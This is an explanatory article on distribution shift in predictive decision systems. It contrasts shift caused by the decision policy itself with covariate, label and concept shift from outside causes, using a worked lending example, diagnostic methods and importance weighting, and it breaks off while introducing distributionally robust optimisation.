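# Data shift caused by a decision policy, compared with covariate shift and other shift from outside

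## Two kinds of change in the data a decision system meets

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, who gets bail, which patients need treatment and whom to hire. These models learn from records of what the organisation knew about each person in past cases and what happened afterwards. Their accuracy on new cases depends on how closely those cases resemble the old ones, and the resemblance often weakens over time. Researchers call any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on a *distribution shift*.

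Some of the difference comes from changes that would have happened whatever the organisation did with its model, such as people ageing, employers closing or a rival bank opening. This is *exogenous shift*. Other changes are caused by the *decision policy*, the rule that turns a person's features into a decision, usually by way of a prediction. A bank that charges risky-looking borrowers more makes their loans harder to repay, and a hospital that follows up its high-risk patients prevents some of the readmissions its model predicted. This is *policy-induced shift*, also called endogenous or performative shift. Lee and Zrnic (2026) make the same distinction in *Partially Performative Prediction*, and add that in practice a shift is rarely purely one or the other.

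### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for a person's features (income, age, payment history), T for the decision, and Y for the outcome that follows, such as default on a loan. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and outcome. It factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The first factoring starts from the mix of people and asks how each sort of person fares. The second starts from how common each outcome is and asks what sort of people have it. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, sort the textbook shifts by which factor moves and which stays put:

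- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones, but a patient of given age and symptoms runs the same risk as before.
- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. A disease is more common at one hospital than at another, but looks the same in the people who have it.
- *Concept shift*: P(Y | X) changes. In the pure case P(X) stays the same, so the same sort of people now fare differently.

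Butler and colleagues list a fourth form, in which P(Y) stays the same but P(X | Y) changes, as when new imaging equipment makes the same disease look different. They also think mixtures of these forms are more common than pure cases in healthcare.

Definitions of covariate shift vary. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) requires only that P(X) change, while Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, also require P(Y | X) to stay the same. The stricter definition is more useful because the standard correction for covariate shift assumes that P(Y | X) does not change.

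### A lender whose default rate rises

Take a lender that records one feature, income, in two bands. Eighty per cent of its applicants are higher-income, and 5% of these default. The other 20% are lower-income, and 20% of these default. Each band contributes four defaults per hundred applicants, so the overall rate is 8%. Suppose that every applicant gets a loan, so that the lender sees every outcome. (A lender that turns people away never learns whether they would have repaid, a problem known as *selective labels*.)

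The lender now deploys a model that sets interest rates. A year later the default rate is 11%.

In case A, a rival bank has drawn away some of the higher-income customers, so applicants are now 60% higher-income and 40% lower-income. The default rate within each income band is unchanged, so this is a covariate shift. The overall default rate is now 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

In case B, the mix of applicants is still 80/20. The model flagged lower-income applicants as risky, so the lender charged them more, and the higher repayments raised their default rate from 20% to 35%. This is a concept shift, and the overall default rate is now 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%.

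A lender that watches only the overall rate cannot tell the two cases apart, yet *importance weighting* corrects the estimate in case A and does nothing in case B. This method counts each training record in proportion to how common such records are in the target data relative to the training data. In case A, each old higher-income record counts 60/80 = 0.75 times and each lower-income record 40/20 = 2 times, and the reweighted records give the right figure, 11%. In case B, both weights equal 1 and the old records still give 8%. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of classifiers that may decline to answer, states more generally that when P(X) has not changed, ratios of feature frequencies carry no information about the correction needed. In its experiments, fresh outcome data did repair a mild concept shift, but only by roughly halving the share of cases that the classifier answered.

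By contrast, a pure label shift that raised the default rate to 11% would leave the original income mix within each outcome group unchanged, with half of the defaulters and about 17% of the repayers being lower-income. The lower-income share of applicants would hardly change (to 21%), and the default rates in the lower and higher income bands would rise to about 26% and 7%. A label shift therefore generally changes P(Y | X) too, but it is distinguished by leaving P(X | Y) unchanged.

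### Form and cause

These formulas don't specify a cause. Covariate shift and concept shift can each come from outside or from the lender's policy. In case A, the lender's own pricing could have produced the same 60/40 mix if its new rates drove away higher-income applicants with better offers elsewhere. The income and repayment records would be identical. In case B, the closure of a large local employer could have caused the rise to 35%, even if the interest rate had no effect.

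Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two hospital examples. A model that supports triage may cause policy-induced covariate shift by changing which patients turn up, while the link between symptoms and illness stays the same. A model that predicts readmission may cause policy-induced concept shift by triggering follow-up care that keeps a high-risk patient at home. Researchers who study sequential decisions call the covariate form "feedback covariate shift", which *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) contrasts with covariate shift that involves no feedback from the learned policy.

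| Form | Cause outside the policy | Cause in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A rival bank draws off higher-income applicants (case A) | A triage model changes which patients arrive |
| Label shift | A disease is more common at a new hospital, with the same symptoms | A disease forecast prompts measures that slow its spread, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | Doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, so the same patient may get a different label | Higher interest raises default among lower-income borrowers (case B) |

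Mishler and Dalmasso show how a policy can produce concept shift with no change at all in the people. Each person has a *potential outcome* for each decision, meaning the outcome that would follow if the lender made that decision, whether or not it does. Let μ₀(x) be the default rate that people with features x would have at the standard interest rate, μ₁(x) the rate they would have at the higher one, and π(x) the share of them who pay the higher one. If X includes everything that bears on both the decision and the outcome, then

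P(Y = 1 | X = x) = (1 − π(x)) · μ₀(x) + π(x) · μ₁(x)

(The general version also averages over unobserved factors.) For lower-income borrowers, μ₀ is 20% and μ₁ is 35%. If the lender raises π from 0 to 1, the observed default rate rises from 20% to 35%; at π = 1/2, it is 27.5%. Neither μ changes, so these borrowers respond to interest as before. The default rate rises only because the lender charges more of them the higher interest rate.

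The formula also shows that the form of a shift depends partly on what the lender chooses to record. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), suggests that a bank might deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default conditional on the rate. With the rate among the features, case B becomes a covariate shift instead of a concept shift, because the chance of default given income *and* rate is constant and only the number of people paying the higher rate has changed. This helps only if the old records include some lower-income borrowers at the higher rate, since otherwise there are no such records to reweight.

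Kehrenberg and colleagues regard another response as harder to fix, in which applicants may change their own features to suit the model. Suppose a quarter of the lower-income applicants present themselves as higher-income without becoming any better at repaying. The higher-income band grows to 85% of applicants, and its default rate rises from 5% to 5.9%. The policy alone has changed both P(X) and P(Y | X), while the overall default rate is still 8%.

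Outside causes of shift also differ from one another. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The input data differ between the two sites, so the investigators try importance weighting, which barely helps. They then find that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, and they fix the problem by calibrating the measurements. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's features, since either can produce the same observed shift. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved estimates of how well the model was performing and how much a repair would help.

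### Why the cause matters for design

A lender choosing among candidate models needs to know whether its choice will affect the data it will face. In case A it will not, because every model would be applied to the same 60/40 mix. The mix may drift further next year, but at any given date it will be the same whichever model the lender chooses. The lender can therefore collect a sample of new applicants, score ten models on it and keep the best.

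In case B, the data a model meets depends on which model the lender chooses. If the model charges lower-income borrowers more, 35% of them will default, and if it charges everyone one flat rate, 20% of them will. No single test set represents both outcomes. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) identifies this dependence as the difference from ordinary theory. Work on learning under distribution shift treats the test distribution as fixed, so it can use samples from that distribution, or prior knowledge about it, to bound a model's error. When the model causes the shift, the test distribution does not exist until someone has picked a model, so nobody can sample it beforehand. The paper shows that learning from the original data alone is impossible if the response to the model can be arbitrary, but possible for some classes of response,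 such as when the chance of an outcome changes linearly in a known way with the prediction each person receives. The lender therefore has to know or assume something about how borrowers react, or find out by trying.

Mistaking the cause is harmful in both cases. A lender in case B that refits its model to the new records will learn that lower-income borrowers default at 35%. That figure is accurate at the current interest rate but misleading as a description of the borrowers, and it seems to justify the interest rate that produced it. A lender in case A that blames its own pricing may scrap a sound model over a change that would have happened anyway.

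The cause matters much less for one use, which is forecasting next year's losses when the lender plans to keep its policy unchanged. For that forecast, 35% is the right number for case B, whatever the cause.

### Where the distinction comes from

Economists debated how forecasts affect the outcomes they predict long before machine learning researchers did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the debate in their survey *Performative Prediction* to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, there is at least one forecast that would come true if published.

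The best-known statement is Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the source of the Lucas critique. An econometric model summarises how people behave. People act based partly on the policy they expect, so a change of policy alters the relationships in the model. Lucas's example is the trade-off between inflation and output. Suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes part of a general price rise for a rise in the relative price of its own good. While average inflation holds steady, an econometrician will find a stable relationship in which higher inflation goes with higher output. If the government then permanently raises average inflation to exploit this relationship, suppliers come to expect the higher rate and the gain in output disappears. Lucas accepted that such models forecast well in the short term but denied that this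 made them useful for predicting the effects of a new policy. He proposed estimating how behaviour varies with the policy itself.

Statisticians studied shift from outside separately. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) deals with surveys and experiments whose participants differ from the wider population. If the model's form is wrong, the best weight in large samples is the ratio of a feature's density in the population to its density in the sample. If the form is right, ordinary unweighted fitting is best. In this setting, the statistician's choice of model does not change the population.

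*Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020, revised 2021) dropped that assumption in machine learning. In its opening example, a bank charges a high interest rate to cover a borrower's default risk, and the rate itself raises that risk. The paper replaces the single fixed distribution of ordinary training with a *distribution map*, which gives the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. To keep the problem tractable, it assumes that the deployed model alone determines the data. This leaves out the rival bank of case A, while Shimodaira's setting leaves out the interest rate of case B.

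### Three measures of group fairness

A shift from either source can also change how a model's errors fall on different groups of people. Let G be a person's group, such as sex or race, and let Ŷ be the model's prediction, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment. *Demographic parity* requires the rate of predicted default, P(Ŷ = 1 | G), to be the same in every group. *Equalised odds* requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, G) to be the same in every group, both among people who go on to default (the true positive rate) and among people who repay (the false positive rate). *Predictive parity* requires each prediction to be right equally often in every group, so that neither P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G) nor P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, G) depends on G. A lender can check demographic parity as soon as it makes its predictions, but it can't check the other two until borrowers have repaid or defaulted.

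## Finding out whether the policy caused the shift

The lender can start diagnosing before deployment, while it can still choose what to record and whom to compare. It begins by listing the ways its decisions could affect the data it later collects. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides a decision system into stages, from a person's arrival to the final decision, and sorts feedback by the stage that the decision alters. This gives five kinds of feedback, which cover every example in the 24 papers reviewed. All five can operate together in lending.

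### Five routes from a decision back to the data

A decision can change who applies, which Pagan and colleagues call a sampling feedback loop. A lender that quotes higher-income applicants a worse rate than its rivals do will see fewer of them. If those who leave would have defaulted as often as those of the same income who stay, the result is a covariate shift. But rivals may compete hardest for people with secure jobs. The remaining higher-income applicants then default more often than before, which adds a concept shift. This loop can nearly remove a group from the data. Pagan and colleagues simulated a content platform where users left if they got no recommendation and newcomers were more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

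An individual feedback loop changes the people themselves. A loan may pay for training that leads to a better job, and a refusal may push someone into more expensive credit. If the change shows up in recorded income, the lender sees a covariate shift. If it affects only savings, which the lender doesn't record, people with the same income now default at a different rate, and the lender sees a concept shift.

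A feature feedback loop changes the lender's measurements of people without changing the people themselves. A credit score rises when a borrower repays and falls after a default. Some applicants also open extra credit lines to raise their score without becoming better at repaying. Pagan and colleagues call such deliberate responses adversarial. Both P(X) and P(Y | X) will usually move, because the people with a given score are no longer the same. The effect can be benign. In another of their simulations, the recorded feature at first understated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeated updating removed the error.

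In an ML model feedback loop, the decision determines which outcomes enter the training data. This is the selective labels problem. For example, a lender's next model trains only on people who got loans, a different mix from the applicants it will score. This gap can appear even if the population doesn't change. If refusals depend only on recorded features, the gap is a covariate shift. If loan officers also relied on impressions that nobody wrote down, P(Y | X) also differs between borrowers and applicants. The lender in the running example gives everyone a loan, so selective labels can't cause a shift in its data.

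Case B, where higher interest raised default among lower-income borrowers from 20% to 35%, is an outcome feedback loop. It produces a concept shift unless the interest rate is one of the model's features. Pagan and colleagues count it as a loop only if the lender reuses the outcomes, for instance to retrain its model. Whether or not the lender does so, 35% of these borrowers default and it bears the losses.

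Pagan and colleagues say that the possible routes depend on what one assumes about the effects of the decision, so the list can suggest hypotheses but can't settle them alone. It helps most when the lender writes down in advance how each route would change its records. For example, if interest causes default, default should rise among borrowers whose rate went up, and rise more where the increase was larger. A similar rise among borrowers whose rate stayed the same would suggest another cause. Finding the expected pattern is weaker evidence that interest was the cause, because the closure of a large employer could produce the same pattern if lower-income borrowers were hit hardest and also had the largest rate increases.

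### Ruling out faults and splitting the change

Once the model is in use, a lender may get an alert that the income mix or the default rate has moved without knowing why. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fixed order for searching a causal map of the whole system. Engineers first identify which subsystem the change came from: the data pipeline, the software that runs the models, or the application that turns predictions into decisions. They then look for the component at fault, and consider causes outside the system only if they find none inside it. In the paper's example, a company predicts which customers will leave and sends them promotions. A shift in its ranking of promotions might come from a failed data job, a new policy on whom to contact, or a service outage that changed how customers behave. The search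 can end without an answer when a quantity has moved but none of its known causes has. The paper outlines the method and leaves its evaluation to future work.

Some evidence supports checking for faults first. In their 2026 tests on customers of a music streaming service, Leest and colleagues estimated a classifier's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, without using new outcomes. The estimate from importance weighting was off by 0.01 when customer behaviour had really changed, but by 0.16 when a simulated fault had set the activity of half the customers to zero. In the fault case, assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

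With faults excluded, the lender can ask what form the shift takes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a fall in a model's performance into a part due to X and a part due to Y given X. Let P be the training data and Q the new data, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss in each on people with features x. The two can only be compared on the sorts of people who appear in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution S, whose density is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities of X in the old and new data. The change in loss is then

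E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle term holds the mix of people fixed and changes their outcomes, so it measures the change in Y given X. The outer terms change only the mix. To estimate the terms, the analyst trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. With equal numbers of each, the analyst weights each old record by its estimated probability of being new and each new record by its estimated probability of being old. This gives the most weight to the types of people whose records the classifier can't identify as old or new.

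Suppose the lender's model predicts a 5% chance of default for higher-income borrowers and 20% for lower-income ones, and that loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The average loss on the old records is 0.070. In case A, a rival bank drew away higher-income applicants and left a 60/40 mix of higher-income to lower-income. The shared distribution is then 72% higher-income and 28% lower-income. In case B, the shared distribution is the original 80/20.

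| Part of the increase in loss | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| X, from the old mix to the shared mix | 0.0090 | 0 |
| Y given X | 0 | 0.0180 |
| X, from the shared mix to the new mix | 0.0135 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0225 | 0.0180 |

Cai and colleagues use census data to show how each term can help in choosing a repair. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and the decomposition assigned much of the drop to Y given X. Adding education to the West Virginia training data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without training on Maryland records. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. The decomposition assigned most of the drop in accuracy to X, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained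 nobody over 25, reweighting could not work, and the remedy was to collect records on older people.

None of these repairs required knowing what caused the shift. In case B the lender does need to know, but the table would look the same if a local employer had closed and the interest rate had done no harm. The method also needs outcomes from the new period, and a lender may wait months to learn of a default.

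### Keeping a random group on the old policy

To find the cause, the lender has to know how this year's borrowers would have fared under last year's policy. It can learn this by keeping a random sample of them on the old interest rate. Any outside change affects both groups, so if they differ by more than chance would produce, the policy must have caused the difference.

In case A, 20% of lower-income borrowers and 5% of higher-income borrowers default at both the old and new rates, so the new rates have not raised default. In case B, 20% of lower-income borrowers default at the old rate and 35% at the new one, and the policy caused the 15-point gap.

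The groups needn't be large. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists), the usual approximation for comparing two proportions gives the number of lower-income borrowers needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 135

Lower-income people make up a fifth of applicants, so getting 135 of them per group takes about 675 applicants per group. A lender that compared only the overall default rates, 8% against 11%, would need about 1,500 per group, because the higher-income borrowers add noise but show no effect. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 20% to 25%, takes many more lower-income borrowers, about 1,090 per group. The groups can also be unequal. If the lender keeps only one borrower in ten on the old rate, it needs about 65 lower-income borrowers on that rate and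 580 on the new one to get the same power as two groups of 135.

The comparison also works when both causes are present. Suppose 20% of lower-income borrowers defaulted last year, and this year 25% default at the old interest rate and 35% at the new one. Five percentage points of the rise would have happened anyway, and the policy caused the other ten.

In case A, assigning people to groups at random after they apply can't show whether the policy caused the shift, because both groups will have the same 60/40 mix whatever caused it. A lender that suspects its prices are driving away higher-income customers has to randomise before people apply, for instance by varying the rate it quotes in letters to potential customers, and then count who applies at each rate.

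### Effects that reach both groups

A comparison group cannot reveal effects of the policy that also reach that group. Suppose the lender publishes its pricing rule, and some lower-income applicants respond by presenting themselves as higher-income. They do this before they know which group they will be in, so the share of apparently higher-income applicants and the default rate among them rise equally in both groups. The lender sees no difference between the groups and wrongly concludes that the shift came from outside.

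Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, state the general problem in the notation of causal inference, where do(·) marks something that the lender sets and does not merely observe. Write Ŷᵢ for the prediction that person i receives and f for the deployed model. When one person's prediction can affect another person's outcome,

E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(Ŷᵢ = f_new(x))]

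The left side is the expected outcome when the lender deploys the new model on everyone. The right side is the expected outcome when it changes only person i's prediction. An experiment on a few hundred borrowers estimates something close to the right side, but the lender usually needs the left side to make its decision. The two could differ if, for example, borrowers charged high rates turned to relatives who were also customers.

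The lender can get around this by randomising whole towns or branches, so that neighbours face the same policy and the same published rule, but this fails if the rule is national news. Randomising by town or branch also requires a larger sample, because borrowers in one town tend to have similar outcomes. If each town supplies 50 lower-income borrowers whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.02, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or about two, to roughly 270 per group. The lender also needs enough towns that a single factory closure can't determine the result.

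### What logged predictions can show

Some lenders will have no random group. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite regulatory requirements on lenders as one reason random interest rates aren't currently observable. They ask when ordinary records are enough to estimate E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the expected outcome for a person with features x if the lender gave them the prediction ŷ. Their method trains a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the logged prediction.

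It is hard to tell whether the policy caused the shift because a deployed model usually gives everyone with the same features the same prediction. In case B, every lower-income borrower got the high-risk prediction and the higher rate. These borrowers might default at 35% at any interest rate, or the higher rate might account for 15 of those 35 percentage points, and the records fit both explanations equally well. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that records from such a model can't identify the effect of its predictions without further assumptions. The records from before deployment include lower-income borrowers at the standard rate, but they come from another year, and we don't know whether something else changed between the two years.

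They describe three situations in which the effect can be identified:

- The predictions contain some randomness, such as noise added to protect privacy. The records then support conclusions about any new model whose predictions each person already had some chance of receiving.
- The deployed model is more complex than the direct link between features and outcome. Suppose the true relation is Y = αx + βŷ. If the model is a straight line, ŷ = ξx, the records reveal only the sum α + βξ. If the model is a curve, ŷ = γx² + ξx, any curvature in the outcomes must come from the predictions, and its size gives β.
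- The predictions come in discrete classes. If people just below an income cut-off pay more than people just above it, a jump in default at the cut-off measures the effect of the higher rate.

The last two situations require substantial assumptions. The curved model helps only if the direct link has no similar curve. The cut-off method identifies the effect only near the cut-off, unless the effects of features and predictions add together. It also fails if applicants adjust their stated income to land on the better side of the cut-off.

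The team tested the method on US census income data with a simulated effect of predictions on outcomes, and checked how well the second model predicted outcomes under a different deployed model. When the deployed model behind the training data was linear and deterministic, including its prediction as an input made the second model less accurate than leaving it out, because the second model attributed the whole effect of the features to the prediction. When the team added even a little noise, gave the deployed model squared terms or rounded its predictions, the second model did as well as one trained directly on data from the new deployment. Errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old one's, so the team recommends changing a deployed model in small steps.

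The simulated effects followed the theory's assumptions, so the experiments show that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not how often they hold. The theory also assumes that P(X) is fixed and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome. It can therefore help with the interest rate in case B, but not with changes in who applies or with applicants who adapt to the rule.

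### Detecting drift by switching decisions over time

At the 2025 AAAI conference, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, proposed a test that looks for changes in which cases arrive. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, switches predictions back and forth over time. It has three stages:

1. It divides the range of a feature into blocks and gives every case in a block the same prediction, whatever the deployed model would have predicted. After a set number of cases, by default 1,000, it swaps the predictions between blocks. A lender might treat lower-income applicants as risky for 1,000 applications and higher-income applicants as risky for the next 1,000.
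2. For each period and each class of outcome, it measures how much more or less common such cases became between the first 100 cases and the last 100.
3. A rank-based statistical test (Mann–Whitney U) compares the changes seen when the predictions were correct with those seen when they were wrong. If predictions have no influence on who arrives, the two sets of changes should look alike.

Because the treatment of a whole block changes at once, the test can detect changes in who applies, which a comparison among existing applicants would miss. But it detects only what happens within one period, so it would miss the reactions of people who take a year to learn a published rule.

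Gower-Winter and colleagues had to simulate all the feedback because they knew of no real dataset in which anyone had established it. Each run used 100,000 cases. Longer periods between swaps improved detection, and sudden changes from outside did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. On a loan dataset of 4,269 records with simulated feedback, the method detected all but the weakest effect almost every time. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20% across the experiments, despite a significance threshold of 1%, so a single alarm is weak evidence.

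Two standard drift detectors gave mixed results on the same problem. ADWIN, which here monitored the features, beat the new method when paired with a model that itself caused drift. But it can't distinguish that drift from any other, so it would raise the same alarm in case A. DDM, which monitors the model's error rate, missed the feedback in every scenario, because a feedback loop can leave the error unchanged or reduce it. The decomposition by Cai and colleagues could also miss a feedback loop if used as a first alarm, because it starts from a fall in performance.

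The lender would have to run such a test early. Detection fell noticeably even when a threshold model handled only a quarter of the cases alongside the checkerboard, because the model had pushed the population towards a state in which it no longer changed. A larger objection is that the method deliberately misclassifies people. The lender would charge some safe borrowers too much in order to see who stops applying, and Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that someone will have to develop another method where this is unethical or infeasible. In case B, the lender can answer the question with far fewer cases, and without making deliberately wrong predictions, by keeping a random group on the old rate.

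### What to log

Most of what these tests need can't be reconstructed later. For each application the lender should keep:

- the features exactly as the model received them, with the version of the data pipeline and any known fault that day;
- the prediction, the version of the model and any cut-off that applied;
- the decision and its terms, including the interest rate and any change a loan officer made;
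- the comparison group, if there is one, and the probability with which the lender assigned the person to it;
- the outcome and the date on which the lender learned it, with loans too recent to judge marked as such;
- the rate the person saw before applying, and a record of those who saw it and went no further.

These records should also include a dated list of outside events, such as a rival's new product or a factory closure, and the date the lender made its rule public.

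The prediction is the item that datasets most often lack, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate how much error its absence can add. Suppose each unit of prediction shifts the outcome by α, and an analyst who has only features and outcomes trains the best possible model on them. When the lender replaces its deployed model, the analyst's squared error rises by α² times the average squared gap between the old and new predictions, and more data of the same kind does not reduce this increase.

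### The EU AI Act on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must build these systems to remove the risk that biased outputs will shape later input data, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable steps against any such feedback loop. The article does not prescribe a test for finding a loop or a comparison group.

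The duty covers only systems that continue to learn, so it leaves out much of what this section has described. It applies to a pricing model that updates itself on each month's repayments, but not to a fixed model, even if that model's interest rates push borrowers into default as in case B. The fixed model must still meet the article's general requirements, which include consistent accuracy throughout its life and resilience to errors that arise from its interaction with people.

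The duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product safety law. A private lender's system in use before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

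The article-by-article text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments leave the wording of Article 15 unchanged. They add Article 4a, which may help with diagnosis. It lets organisations that provide or use AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A lender that only uses a high-risk system is allowed to process such data under strict safeguards, but Article 4a does not require it to check for bias.

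## Designing for shift that comes from outside

How a lender should prepare for shift from outside depends on what it can observe about the new applicants. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for covariate shift by the data they need from the new population. Transfer learning uses labelled cases, domain adaptation uses unlabelled ones, and domain generalisation uses none. For the lender, a labelled case is a loan with a known outcome, which may take a year to obtain. The features of new applicants arrive with their applications, and importance weighting needs no other data from them. Before any of them apply, the lender can train a model for a range of possible populations, or rely on features whose link with default is stable.

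### Importance weighting step by step

Let P be the old records and Q the new applicants, with p(x) and q(x) the share of each that has features x. The lender wants a model f with a low average loss on Q, but it has outcomes only from P. Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss when the model predicts f(x) and the outcome is y. The average loss on the new applicants is

R_Q(f) = Σₓ q(x) · Σ_y Q(y | x) · ℓ(f(x), y)

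If the chance of each outcome given the features has not changed, the lender can replace Q(y | x) with P(y | x). Multiplying and dividing by p(x) then gives

R_Q(f) = Σₓ p(x) · w(x) · Σ_y P(y | x) · ℓ(f(x), y) = E_P[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The right-hand side is an average over old records, so the lender can estimate it and train a model to minimise it. In the derivation, replacing Q(y | x) requires that the distribution of Y given X be unchanged, and dividing by p(x) requires that the old records include every sort of person found among the new applicants. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) states the identity for any function of the features and the outcome, so the same weights can correct an estimated default rate as well as a training loss.

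In case A, where a rival bank drew away higher-income customers, the weights of 0.75 and 2 give an estimated default rate of

0.8 × 0.75 × 5% + 0.2 × 2 × 20% = 3% + 8% = 11%

Without weights, the old records give an estimated default rate of 8%. The weights also correct the estimated squared error of a model that predicts each band's old default rate, raising it from 0.070 to 0.0925.

In case B, higher interest raised default but left the income mix unchanged, so both weights equal 1. The true figures are 11% and 0.088, but the estimates stay at 8% and 0.070, and more old records would not correct them.

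Weighting changes the trained model only if the model is too simple to fit each group separately. A model that makes a separate prediction for each income band learns 5% and 20% with or without weights, but a model that makes one prediction for everybody learns 8% without weights and 11% with them.

### When a few records carry most of the weight

Weighting increases variance because the estimate depends more heavily on some records than on others. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. In case A, 10,000 old records have an effective sample size of about 8,000.

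A larger shift reduces precision far more. Suppose lower-income people made up 1% of the old records and make up 40% of the new applicants. Each lower-income record now has a weight of 40, and each higher-income record has a weight of 0.61. With these weights, 10,000 records give an estimate about as precise as 610 equally weighted records would, because the precision depends mainly on the 100 lower-income people.

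Weights can grow without limit even when the old data cover the whole target distribution. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the old data but has density −log(x) in the new data. The weight is then −log(x), which goes to infinity as x approaches 0.

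One remedy is to temper the weights by raising each to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 gives unweighted training and λ = 1 gives the full correction. In the example above, λ = 1/2 reduces the weight of 40 to 6.3 and raises the effective sample size from 610 to about 7,000. But the correction is then much too weak. Lower-income people make up 8% of the weighted records instead of 40%, and the estimated default rate is 6.1% instead of the true 11%.

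Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 records, the fully weighted estimate has a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points, so the lender should keep the full weights. With 1,000 records, just ten of them from lower-income borrowers, the standard error is about 5 points and the two estimates are about equally inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues fit a least-squares model at each of several values of the exponent λ, then average the fitted models in proportions chosen from the data. If the model's form is wrong, the average does as well, in large samples, as the best possible mixture of the candidates. If the form is right, a suitable penalty moves the average towards the unweighted fit, where it should be according to Shimodaira's result. In their simulations and a test on real data, averaging often beat rules that pick one exponent. Their theory covers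 linear models with a fixed number of terms, so it doesn't extend automatically to the tree ensembles that many lenders use.

Liu, Fan and colleagues address an earlier step, estimating the weights. A lender can count applicants when there are only two income bands, but with dozens of features it needs a statistical estimate, and very large ratios are hard to estimate. Their method first estimates a ratio that compares the new applicants with a blend of the old and new groups. For a half-and-half blend, this ratio is q / (½p + ½q), which cannot exceed 2. The method caps the estimate a little below the ratio's maximum, then converts it back to an ordinary weight. Their guarantees for the final model require the number of unlabelled cases to grow as a power of the number of labelled ones. A lender can often meet this requirement because it sees many more applications than completed loans.

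### Training for the worst case in a set

A lender preparing for next year has no new applicants to count. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single target with a set 𝓑 of distributions that the lender considers possible, and looks for the model whose worst average loss over the set is lowest:

min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝓑 of E_Q[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y)] ]

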